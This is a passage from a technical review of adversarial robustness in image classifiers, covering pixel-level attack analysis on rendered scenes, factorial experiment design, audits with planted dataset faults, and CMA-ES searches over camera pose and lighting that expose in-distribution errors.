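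Pixel effects may also influence what a network learns. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained a classifier on Square, a synthetic dataset with four latent factors: the brightness of a small square, its two position coordinates and the brightness of the background. The correct class depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness was correlated with it. The network learned to rely on the background. They attribute this to both the correlation and the background's larger area, but they did not train a comparison network with a smaller background, so it is unknown how much the area contributed.

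A pixel effect that is large compared with the attack bound is reassuring but not sufficient, because changes in other factors can offset most of it. For example, white ground under a red spotlight can look much like red ground under a white one, so changing the spotlight's hue can undo most of the pixel effect of changing the ground's hue. A careful check therefore looks for the scene closest to the original image in which factor $i$ is clearly different and all other factors are free to vary. If every such scene is more than $2\varepsilon$ from the original image, the attacked image is still closer to the original than to any of them.

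That search is slow, but a quicker check needs only one new rendering per attack. The experimenter renders a scene using the factor values that the network estimates from the attacked image. If this rendering is further from the attacked image than the original image is, the estimates fit the attacked image less well than the true factors do, and they count as an error. If it is closer, the attack may have produced a reasonable image of a different scene.

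### How much vulnerability can a network avoid?

A simple model separates the vulnerability that comes from the rendered images from the vulnerability that a particular network adds. Suppose the renderer is linear, so that factors $z$ produce the image $x = Gz$ for a matrix $G$. Column $g_i$ is the change in the image when factor $i$ increases by one unit, and its length is the factor's pixel effect. Suppose also that the network is a matrix $F$ that recovers every factor exactly, so $FG = I$ and $F$ is a left inverse of $G$.

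The estimate of factor $i$ is the product of row $r_i$ of $F$ with the image. A change $\delta$ shifts this estimate by $r_i \cdot \delta$. Under an L2 bound, the shift is largest when $\delta$ points along $r_i$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon\,\|r_i\|$$

So the vulnerability of a factor depends only on the length of its row. How short can that row be? Because $FG = I$, the row must satisfy $r_i \cdot g_i = 1$ and $r_i \cdot g_j = 0$ for every other column. Split $g_i$ into a part that lies in the span of the other columns and a part $h_i$ at right angles to them. The span of the other columns is the set of all image changes that the other factors can produce. The row gives zero for anything in it, so $r_i \cdot h_i = 1$, and therefore

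$$\|r_i\| \ge \frac{1}{\|h_i\|} = \frac{1}{\|g_i\| \sin\theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and the span. The length of $h_i$ is the distance from column $i$ to the span of the others. A factor is hard to protect if it barely changes the image, or if other factors can imitate its effect.

The row $h_i / \|h_i\|^2$ reaches this minimum. Every other exact network adds a row $n_i$ that gives zero on all columns, which is row $i$ of a matrix $N$ with $NG = 0$. Since $n_i$ is at right angles to every rendered image, the squares of the lengths add:

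$$\|r_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{\|h_i\|^2} + \|n_i\|^2$$

The first term depends only on the renderer. The second measures the network's sensitivity to off-manifold directions. A network could avoid this sensitivity and still make equally good estimates on rendered images.

An invented three-pixel example shows the size of these effects. One pixel shows the ground, another shows the teapot, and the third shows a corner that stays black in every scene. The two latent factors are the brightness of the ground and the brightness of the teapot, each ranging from 0 to 1. The attack bound is $\varepsilon = 1$.

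| Case | Ground column | Teapot column | Largest shift, ground | Largest shift, teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Teapot also lights the ground | (10, 0, 0) | (1.73, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate effects, but the network also uses the corner | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 3.0 | 0.5 |

When the effects are separate, the shifts are 1/10 and 1/2. If light from the teapot also reaches the ground, the teapot's column still has length 2 but is now at 30 degrees to the ground's column. Its distance from the ground's column is only 1, so its shift doubles to 1.0.

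In the last case, the network's row for the ground is (0.1, 0, 3). The corner is black in every rendered image, so its weight of 3 has no effect there, and no test on unaltered images could distinguish this network from the safest one. But an attacker who brightens the corner can shift the estimate by $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.0$, 30 times as far as before.

For the shortest possible row, the worst change points along $h_i$, and a combination of factor changes could produce exactly the same picture. The network gives the correct answer for this new picture, so the part that comes from the renderer is not strictly an error. Only the off-manifold part makes the network wrong about the picture it is shown.

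Results from Bender and colleagues fit the idea that off-manifold sensitivity differs between networks. They searched for image changes that flipped the Square classifier's decision, then tested the changed images on a second network trained to imitate it from a different random start. When a generative model kept the changed images close to realistic ones, 96.1% of the successful changes also flipped the second network's decision, compared with 41.4% without that restriction. This evidence is indirect because the search had no fixed norm bound and the unrestricted search flipped the original classifier's decision on only 48.5% of images, so the two percentages cover different images.

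### When the renderer is not linear

Real renderers are not linear, but the same calculation works approximately around a single scene. The experimenter changes each factor slightly, renders the result and subtracts the original image, which gives one column per factor. The gradient of $f_i$ with respect to the pixels replaces row $r_i$. Multiplying the gradient's length by the distance from column $i$ to the span of the other columns gives a ratio. A ratio near 1 means the network is about as robust as the images allow. The corner-reading network above would score 30 for the ground.

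For 3DIdent, this takes ten extra renderings per scene. At two seconds each, 500 scenes with their base images would take about three hours.

Four things can go wrong:

- **Sharp edges.** Suppose an edge 100 pixels long separates regions that differ in brightness by 0.5. Moving it by one pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of 5, but moving it by four pixels changes the image by only 10. The column therefore depends on the size of the step, so the experimenter should try several.
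- **Distant scenes that look alike.** The columns describe only the scenes near the starting point. Even if no two settings give exactly the same image, two very different ones may still give images closer together than the attack bound.
- **Imperfect estimates.** The derivation assumes that the network recovers every factor exactly. A network can be accurate to within 3% of the range and still have the wrong slope at many points, because training penalises wrong values and not wrong slopes. The ratio can then fall below 1.
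- **Large bounds.** The gradient changes as the image moves. A many-step attack may find a much larger shift than the gradient at the starting image predicts, or a smaller one if the output levels off.

The comparison should therefore report both the calculated ratio and the attack result. If they agree at small perturbation bounds but differ at larger ones, curvature is the likely reason.

### One factor at a time or several together

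So far, the attack has changed the image's pixels while the scene stayed fixed. The next step is to compare scenes, for example to find out whether sidelight makes objects easier to misclassify. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline scene can miss the most important result.

In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter measures the robust accuracy of a network that names the object in a picture, under two kinds of light and two kinds of object colour.

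| | Object contrasts with ground | Object matches ground |
|---|---|---|
| Light from above | 80% | 70% |
| Light from the side | 70% | 30% |

Changing only the light costs 10 percentage points, and so does changing only the colour. Adding the two effects predicts 60% when both change. The actual value is 30%, so there is an interaction of −30 points:

$$30 - 70 - 70 + 80 = -30$$

An experimenter who changed one factor at a time would never render the images for the bottom right cell, and would conclude that neither factor matters much. A factorial design includes every combination. The textbook chapter *Inference for Full and Fractional Factorial Studies* explains that an interaction appears as non-parallel lines in a plot of the averages. Here, matching the object's colour to the ground lowers the line for overhead light by 10 points and the line for sidelight by 40.

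Statistical software may report the same interaction as −15, because many textbooks define an interaction as half the difference between the two drops. These textbooks also define the main effect of colour as the average of the two drops, −25, which is a larger drop than the −10 seen from the baseline alone. A report should state which definitions it uses.

A low baseline can create an interaction by itself, because accuracy can't fall below zero. If the baseline were 40% and each change alone lowered accuracy to 10%, adding the separate effects would predict −20% for both changes together. Ordinary networks often score close to zero under the standard perturbation bound, so the experimenter should choose a smaller bound at which the baseline is well above zero.

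Factorial designs also use data more efficiently than changing one factor at a time. Czitrom (1999), in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments*, argues this for experiments with two or more factors. Stat-Ease, which makes software for planning experiments, gives an example with three factors at two levels each. A factorial design takes eight runs, with each factor high in four and low in the other four. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 runs to reach the same precision, four at the baseline and four more for each factor.

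One-at-a-time plans are better suited to searching than to explaining. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer studied adaptive plans, which keep each change that improves the result before trying the next. They used simulations based on 27 published factorial experiments and judged the plans by the improvement achieved rather than by how well they estimated effects. In the invented table, an adaptive search for the worst scene would succeed, going from 80% to 70% to 30%. But whichever factor it changed second would appear to cause 40 of the 50 points lost.

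### Smaller designs and repeated scenes

Testing every combination of scene factors is often practical. Ten factors at two levels each make 1,024 combinations, and rendering each one once takes about 34 minutes at 3DIdent's speed. Testing every combination is harder when each one requires a newly trained network. Five choices about the training data, with two options each, would require 32 networks, plus any repeat runs to measure the variation between training runs.

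Fractional designs use only some of the combinations, so they mix effects together. For five factors A to E in eight runs, a common plan sets A, B and C freely, makes D high whenever A and B match (both high or both low), and makes E high whenever A and C match. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* classifies this as a resolution III design, which means it can't separate some single-factor effects from interactions between two factors. In this plan, all five single-factor effects are mixed with such interactions. The estimate for D, for example, also contains the interaction between A and B.

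The invented accuracies show how misleading this can be. Let A be the light and B the object's colour, and suppose D has no effect. D is high in the cells with 80% and 30%, which average 55%, and low in the two cells with 70%. The experimenter would conclude that D lowers robust accuracy by 15 points.

With four factors, eight runs are enough to avoid this problem. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a plan that keeps the four single-factor effects free of two-factor interactions, although it still mixes those interactions with one another in pairs. With five factors, a 16-run plan can separate all single-factor effects and two-factor interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are small. Changing one factor at a time means ignoring all interactions without any data on them. The blog post *interaction effects* (2022) instead recommends varying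 several factors together in a first round and using the results to decide which interactions to ignore.

The analysis must also account for repeated use of the same scenes. Standard analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in a result among the factors, assumes independent measurements. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) violated this assumption by testing different model settings on the same medical slides. It therefore used ANOVA only to compare how much variation each factor explains and did not test for statistical significance.

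A rendering experiment can easily avoid this problem by rendering each base scene in all four versions of the table, so that each scene provides its own interaction value. For a scene that the network classifies correctly under attack in every version except the one with both changes, the value is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. The base scenes are independent, so the average of these values has a valid standard error. With 500 different scenes in each cell, the interaction of −30 points would have a standard error of about 4 points. Using the same scenes in every cell usually reduces the standard error, because differences in difficulty between scenes cancel out.

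### An audit with planted faults

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applied this kind of planning to image models. He trained networks on deliberately flawed data and tested whether ANOVA could find the flaws. He analysed the loss on images that had not been attacked, but the method works for any value recorded per image, including $V_i$.

In his main experiment, Sarkar trained a small network to classify shapes using 30,000 dSprites images with two deliberate faults. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only 5 of the 40 orientations occurred. He then measured the network's loss on 5,000 images without these faults and calculated an F statistic for each factor. F compares the variation in loss between groups, such as images with different orientations, to the variation within them. It is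 close to 1 if the factor doesn't affect the average loss.

F alone does not measure the size of an effect, because it also depends on how many values the factor has. The measure omega squared, which the pathology study used, estimates the share of the total variation that a factor explains. For $n$ images and a factor with $k$ values, it follows from F:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{(k-1)(F-1)}{(k-1)(F-1) + n}$$

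The table adds this share to the values that Sarkar reports.

| Factor | Planted fault | F before correction | Share of variation before | F after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | None (the correct answer) | 219.7 | 8.0% | 8.3 |
| Orientation | 5 of 40 values in training | 45.9 | 25.9% | 20.3 |
| Scale | None | 5.8 | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | Tied to shape | 2.1 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
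| Vertical position | None | 1.5 | 0.3% | 1.5 |

The audit easily found the missing orientations. It also flagged horizontal position as statistically significant, but the effect was tiny even though position predicted shape perfectly in training. This is probably because Sarkar tested each factor separately. At any position, a network that classifies by position alone would be right about one shape and wrong about the other two, so its average accuracy would be one third everywhere. A test of position alone would find nothing, and only a table of shape against position would reveal the shortcut. Sarkar acknowledges that data with strong interactions may need an analysis of several factors together. This applies to shortcuts, which are interactions between a nuisance factor and the correct answer.

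He also describes an eight-run plan for cases where a large balanced test set is unavailable. The plan uses the rules for D and E given above, so it is resolution III, not resolution IV as he states. A resolution IV plan would keep single-factor effects free of two-factor interactions. The error does not affect his results, because he ran the audits on full balanced test sets.

Sarkar next added 3,000 new images that targeted the two faults, which raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 49.9% to 79.0%. Accuracy rose only to 75.1% when he also penalised the network for responding to horizontal position. But the same number of randomly chosen images raised accuracy to 82.4%, and another form of broad random sampling raised it to 85.1%. He treats these two results as reference values because they draw on the full balanced dataset. However, anyone with a working renderer can generate such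 data, so the experiment supports using the audit to diagnose a fault more than to choose training images.

In a second experiment, a network learned to outline objects in generated scenes with six factors. Its training scenes varied only in the objects' material. Background complexity was the main problem identified in the audit, with an F of 89.8. After correction with the penalty, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 0.948 to 0.998, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that suppressing one nuisance factor made the network more sensitive to others. A simpler possibility is that F, which is a ratio, became large because a nearly perfect network leaves very little variation within each group, so even a small difference between camera angles can produce a large F. Reporting the average loss at each camera angle would distinguish the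 two explanations.

The third experiment tested whether the method can expose a faulty renderer. Sarkar altered a generator of coloured shapes so that changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, by up to 30%. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Without the unaltered generator for comparison, a high F for style could equally mean that the network is sensitive to style itself, so the experimenter would still need to measure the rendered objects directly.

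## Changing the scene: small shifts in pose, camera and light that cause errors

Sarkar's audits compare average losses between groups of images, so they can miss errors that occur only in small pockets of the range of possible scenes. A network might do well on side-lit objects in general and still fail when the lamp beside one particular object moves by two degrees. A scene search looks for such errors from one starting scene at a time:

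1. Choose a scene that the network classifies correctly and record its latent factors.
2. Propose several new values for the factors under study, close to the starting values, and keep the other factors fixed.
3. Reject any proposal outside the allowed range. If the training scenes came from the same range, every remaining proposal is in-distribution.
4. Render each proposal and run the network on the image.
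5. Stop if the network gives a wrong class. Otherwise, score each proposal by the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
6. Use the scores to choose new proposals that should lower this probability further, and return to step 3.

Repeating the search from many starting scenes gives the attack rate, which is the share of those scenes where the search finds an error nearby. A better search might find errors near more of them, so this rate is a lower bound on the share of scenes that have an error nearby.

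### Searching with and without gradients

Step 6 can use a gradient, as PGD does. The loss depends on the image, and the image depends on the latent factors, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}$$

The first term on the right is the pixel gradient that PGD uses. The second is the rate at which each pixel value changes with each latent factor. Most renderers can't provide this rate because they compute which surface is visible at each pixel, and the result changes abruptly at the edge of an object. A differentiable renderer makes this change gradual so that the rate exists everywhere.

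Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, considered three ways to search for object poses that a network misclassifies. They could follow the gradient through a differentiable renderer, but its images were of lower quality and it was several orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary renderer. They could also estimate the gradient with an ordinary renderer, by nudging each parameter up and down and comparing the losses:

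$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{L(z_i + h/2) - L(z_i - h/2)}{h}$$

This takes two renderings per parameter at each step. A pose had nine parameters, three for position and a sine and cosine for each of three angles, so a search of 100 steps needs 1,800 renderings. The third method, trying random poses, was a serious option because the network's confidence rises and falls many times across the range of poses, so a search that only follows the gradient can stop at a pose that is only the worst among those nearby.

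Madan and colleagues also found that, in their scenes, gradient descent through a differentiable renderer struggled to find errors within the training distribution, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. A camera search can move in only about ten directions and may get stuck at a local optimum, while a pixel attack has thousands and can usually find one that raises the loss.

They therefore used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only the scores. CMA-ES draws its proposals from a bell-shaped cloud around a central point. After each round, it moves the centre towards the best proposals and reshapes the cloud to favour the directions that led to them. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, use the same method to search over object poses and write the two updates as

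$$\mu^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, z_{(i)}$$

$$\Sigma^{t+1} = (1-\eta_1-\eta_\mu)\,\Sigma^{t} + \eta_1\, p\,p^{\top} + \eta_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i\, d_i^{\top}, \qquad d_i = \frac{z_{(i)}-\mu^{t}}{\sigma^{t}}$$

Here $\mu^t$ is the centre of the cloud in round $t$, $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(k)}$ are the $k$ best proposals, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ sets the shape of the cloud and the step size $\sigma$ sets its scale. The vector $p$ is a running record of how the centre has moved, so steady progress in one direction stretches the cloud that way. The rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_\mu$ control how quickly updates replace the old shape.

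Suppose the search varies only the angle of the camera and the angle of the lamp, starting from a centre of (0, 0) with a step size of 1. The two best proposals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with equal weights. The centre moves to (1.5, 1.5), and the last term of the second formula contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

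before multiplication by $\eta_\mu$. The positive values off the diagonal mean that the next proposals will tend to turn the camera and the lamp in the same direction. A search that changed one factor at a time could not learn this.

The supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025) describes CMA-ES as especially effective for problems with 3 to 300 variables. That range covers most scenes but not the thousands of values in a pixel attack. Researchers can also combine CMA-ES with gradient steps. The method in *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) draws proposals with CMA, improves each with PGD, and uses the results to update the distribution it samples from. The paper reports that this method outperforms existing ones on searches over pose, lighting and materials.

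Research on small changes in lighting is scarce. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 works related to attacks through differentiable rendering. Of these, 15 alter an object's texture, five its pose and only two the lighting, which the paper attributes to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

### Unfamiliar poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most were vehicles, and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. Their main target was Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet that classified 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 83.23% on 36 ordinary views of each 3D object, so switching from photographs to renderings did not by itself cause widespread errors.

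They then placed each object at random angles and positions in the frame, against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of these images correctly. Rotating an object from a correctly classified pose by as little as 8.02 degrees in pitch, 9.17 in roll or 10.31 in yaw could cause an error. Across all poses, the network assigned the 30 objects to 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

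The 3.09% comes from random poses, which include objects that are upside down or far away, so it doesn't estimate how often the network fails on images that people find easy. The correct classifications clustered at positions close to the camera, so the objects' small size in the picture probably caused many errors. Unusual rotation also mattered, since the network did much better on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side.

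Alcorn and colleagues also report that ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. This is little evidence that the two networks share a weakness if ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of random poses, because about that many would then transfer by chance.

They found that accuracy under bright, medium and dim light differed by at most 2.29 percentage points for the median object, and concluded that accuracy is low under all lighting conditions. But accuracy was about 3% and could hardly fall further, so the experiment could not have shown how much a change of light matters for an object in a familiar pose.

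ImageNet contains few photographs of overturned buses, so most of the random poses were outside the training distribution. The errors are therefore consistent with the view that networks fail only on images unlike their training images. Testing this view requires control over the training distribution.

### Errors inside the training distribution

Madan and colleagues built such a distribution from ShapeNet models. They chose 11 categories with 40 models each and rendered every model under 1,000 combinations of camera and light, which gives 440,000 training images. They replaced every surface with one plain, matt material and kept the background constant, so a network could not use texture or scenery to identify the object. Each scene had the following variable settings:

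- **Camera (10 numbers).** The camera's position, the point it faces and its upward direction take three numbers each, and the angle of view takes one. The camera's distance from the centre of the scene ranges from 0.5 to 8 units and its angle of view from 35 to 100 degrees.
- **Lights (11 numbers each).** A scene has one to four lights. Position, the point the light faces and colour take three numbers each, and the size of the light takes two.

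The settings do not depend on the object's category, but they are not all independent of one another. The points that the camera and lights face depend on the camera's position, which keeps the object in view and well lit.

Their method, CMA-Search, uses CMA-ES to search for scenes that cause errors. It starts from a new image that the network classifies correctly, varies either the camera or the lights within their training ranges, and stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. They measured each attack rate on 20 starting images and averaged it over 10 repeats. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distance from the starting scene to the error, as a percentage of the parameters' range.

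| Network | Camera attack rate | Camera change | Light attack rate | Light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83 ± 1.33 | 42% | 6.52 ± 5.68 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 58% | 1.79 ± 1.46 | 36% | 5.36 ± 3.70 |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32 ± 2.09 | 40% | 7.03 ± 5.10 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22 ± 2.16 | 25% | 6.72 ± 5.41 |
| ViT | 85% | 1.34 ± 1.16 | 65% | 4.63 ± 3.49 |
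| DeiT | 85% | 1.27 ± 0.81 | 51% | 4.54 ± 2.75 |
| DeiT, distilled | 86% | 1.22 ± 0.87 | 55% | 4.49 ± 2.27 |

The first four models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The other three are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare the patches. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, gives the same rates of 71% for the camera and 42% for light.

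The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks were designed to give stable answers when an object shifts within the image. Their lower camera attack rates suggest that this helps, but about half of the searches still succeeded. Moving the camera also changes the perspective and hides or reveals parts of the object, and a guarantee of stability under shifts doesn't cover these effects.

If each repeat used new images, each rate is based on 200 searches and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gap between ResNet18 and the transformers is too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen. It could still be specific to these trained networks, because Madan and colleagues' experiments on simple numerical data showed that robustness can depend strongly on the initial random weights. A fair ranking of architectures would require training each one several times.

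It is also unclear whether the networks are really more robust to changes of light. A scene with four lights has 44 light settings, compared with 10 for the camera, and 15 rounds may be too few to search all 44 well. Running the light search for longer would show whether the attack rate keeps rising.

### Are these errors adversarial examples?

Madan and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are widespread within the training distribution, and that this supports the explanation based on true class boundaries. Their results are a problem for any theory that attributes all adversarial examples to differences between training and test data, but there are several objections to their conclusion about class boundaries.

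#### Ordinary test error

The networks misclassified between 18% and 42% of ordinary test images, which were new images of the 3D models seen in training (accuracy 0.58 to 0.82). Errors this frequent are easy to find. A search with ten proposals per round would render 150 scenes in 15 rounds. If these were random scenes from the whole distribution and the error rate were 18%, the chance of finding no error would be less than one in a trillion.

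Madan and colleagues reply that CMA-Search starts only from correctly classified images and finds errors very close to them. These distances show how the errors are spread, which the error rate does not. Suppose that a network with 82% accuracy failed only when the camera was in the outermost 18% of its range of distances. A typical correctly classified scene would then be 41% of the range away from any error. With 58% accuracy, the gap would still be 29%. CMA-Search found errors less than 2.5% away on average, so they can't all lie in one block and must be finely mixed with the correct classifications. Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they plotted the camera settings of misclassified images.

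However, the average distance covers only successful searches. For ResNet18, the 1.83% excludes the 29% of starting images for which the camera search found no error.

Fine mixing could also simply result from sparse training data. As in 3DIdent, the images are spread thinly. A grid with only two values for each of the ten camera settings has 1,024 points, more than the number of views per object. A test scene can therefore fall within every training range and still be far from the nearest training scene. A network that has learned an object imperfectly from so few views might make scattered mistakes everywhere.

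The most useful control would be to test random changes of the same size. If a fifth of random 1.83% camera moves caused an error, the network would be unreliable around that scene, and random sampling would be enough to find errors. If only one in a thousand did, the errors would be rare, much like those found by pixel attacks, and finding them would require a search.

Another solution is to start with objects that networks recognise reliably. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) uses 92 object models chosen because they are easy to classify, and checks that the networks do well on them in a standard pose and good light. It then measures which correct predictions stay correct as the pose, scale, camera or occlusion changes. Nearly all the networks that Madan and colleagues attacked in their numerical experiments were more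 than 99% accurate, and many still had errors near correctly classified points. This is a partial answer of the same kind, but it does not automatically apply to rendered objects.

#### Visibility

An adversarial change should be hard to see, but its size as a percentage of a parameter's range doesn't show how visible it is. The camera can be up to 8 units from the centre in any direction, so each position coordinate spans 16 units, and 1.83% of this is 0.29 units. Moving the camera sideways by 0.29 units turns the view of the object by about 2 degrees when the camera is 8 units away, but by about 30 degrees when it is 0.5 units away, which anyone would notice.

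Some parameter changes have no visible effect. Madan and colleagues describe the relation between scene settings and images as one-to-one, but they use ten numbers for a camera that has only seven independent degrees of freedom: three for position, three for orientation and one for angle of view. For example, doubling the length of the arrow that gives the camera's upward direction leaves the image unchanged but still counts as distance between the two settings.

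Madan and colleagues present pairs of images from before and after the search, in which the differences in perspective are subtle. The pairs show that some of the errors follow from changes that are hard to see, but not how many do. Reporting how much each change alters the pixels, or asking people to pick the altered image from a pair shown briefly, would give a number that could be compared across experiments.

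#### The true class boundary

In their numerical experiments, Madan and colleagues could plot the errors beside the true class boundary. They acknowledge that they could not do this for images, because the transition between two object categories is hard to define. They argue that finding errors so close to correctly classified images still supports the explanation based on true boundaries.

This support is weak because CMA-Search varied the camera and light, which are nuisance factors that never change an object's true category, so no true boundary exists among those settings. If a boundary lies near a misclassified image, it must be in image space, where a picture of a chair from an odd angle might be close to a picture of some other object. An experimenter could test this by using the renderer to search the settings of every other category for the picture most similar to each misclassified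 image, then doing the same for correctly classified images. If the explanation is right, the misclassified images will have closer neighbours from other categories than the correctly classified ones do.

Some of the errors may be on the boundary itself, in views that no observer could classify. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) call these accidental viewpoints in *Not all Views are Created Equal*. An example is a painting seen exactly edge-on, which looks like a thin line. They tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on renderings of household products. The right category was among its five best guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual views and 3.0% of accidental ones.

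The drop to 3.0% comes mostly from the pictures and only partly from a defect in CLIP. Madan and colleagues placed their cameras uniformly in all directions, so their scenes include edge-on views of flat objects, and a search for low confidence will tend to move towards these views. The attack rate would be lower, by an unknown amount, if it covered only views that people can identify.

### Newer networks

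Later experiments give conflicting results on whether transformers are more fragile than convolutional networks. Dong and colleagues' 2022 attack, ViewFool, learns a 3D representation of an object from 100 images, then searches for viewpoints that cause errors. According to Hull and colleagues' summary, the transformer ViT-B/16 was more robust to these attacks than the convolutional network ResNet-50, the reverse of the order in the table above. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) compares the two types on photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, backgrounds and weather, and reports that performance falls by about the same amount in both.

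Training data may explain the disagreement. Transformers tend to need more data than convolutional networks, and Madan and colleagues trained on fewer than half a million images of 440 objects. Pretraining lowered ResNet18's camera attack rate from 71% to 58%, so a pretrained transformer might also have done better. The differences in the table are between networks trained on this dataset and may not hold for the architectures in general.

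The largest networks still fail when a search chooses the pose. Ruan and colleagues built a search that cuts the main object out of a single photograph, reconstructs it in 3D, changes its rotation, position and size, and uses a generative model to blend it back into the background. CMA-ES chooses the six pose parameters over 15 rounds. A second network scores how natural each image looks, to discourage distorted images. The table gives accuracy on 300 ImageNet photographs.

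| Network | Parameters | Original photographs | Random poses | Worst pose found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 149 million | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 94.4% | 61.7% | 15.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 2.5 billion | 96.4% | 63.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 4.1 billion | 81.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |

The random poses provide the control needed to interpret the attack rates in CMA-Search. For the smallest OpenCLIP network, random poses lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points and the search lowered it by another 45, so the worst poses are much more harmful than typical ones. Making the network 17 times larger made almost no difference.

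Poor image quality probably accounts for part of the drop in accuracy. Even with the added network, the generated images scored only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism and for physical plausibility. To test the effect of image quality, Ruan and colleagues posed 12 real objects in the ways that the search had found and filmed them. The classifier was correct on all the ordinary photographs, none of the generated images and 51.3% of the video frames. The poses are therefore hard for the classifier even with real objects, but about half of the drop disappeared when real video replaced the generated images. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap between the video and the generated images to differences in the data and to unsteady camera settings.

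They also tested GPT-4o, a commercial model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy fell from 75.4% on the original photographs to 56.3% with random poses and 50.3% with the worst poses. The worst poses lowered accuracy only 6 points more than random ones, perhaps because the search for them used a version of CLIP instead of GPT-4o, which it could not access. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the commercial models that have since replaced it.

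The poses in these searches can differ greatly from the original, so they show that networks depend on viewpoint without showing how small a change is enough. Michalkiewicz and colleagues come closer to that question. For each view of an object, they calculated how much a network's output changes between that view and its nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{ins}_f(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} d_f\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

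Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbouring views, $f(v)$ is the network's output for view $v$, and $d_f$ is a distance between outputs. The renderings of household products include 72 views of each object, spaced 5 degrees apart. A view counts as unstable if its score is in the top 3%, and unstable views are divided into accidental and merely unusual ones.

The unusual views are more informative because most should still be recognisable. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each of nine networks, and all nine did worse on unusual views. Accuracy fell from 95.3% on stable views to 76.4% on unusual ones for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and from 99.1% to 88.4% for ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network.

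The unusual views mostly differed between networks. On average, the sets for two networks shared only 12% of their combined members, compared with 52% for accidental views. Geometry makes a view accidental for every observer, whereas unusual views seem to depend on what each network has learned. The division between the two groups is rough, however, because it was made automatically and matched one human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental in only 78.3% of cases on average.

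Changes far smaller than 5 degrees can also affect predictions. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which the predictions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP change when the image shifts by a single pixel, about as far as a tiny turn of the camera would move it. Such a shift is too small for anyone to see, so the objection about visibility does not apply here.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, appears to be more stable when the viewpoint changes. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), it used reference views to outline objects in new views better than the other networks compared. Networks trained mainly to match images with text generally did worse. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in both the amount of training data and the training method, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

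*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Bamberg, varies more factors than any of these studies. Leinberger rendered ShapeNet objects in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine, and varied the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. All types of network were much less accurate on the renderings than on photographs. ResNet-50 declined drastically, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 declined much less. All the networks had trouble with objects seen from directly above.

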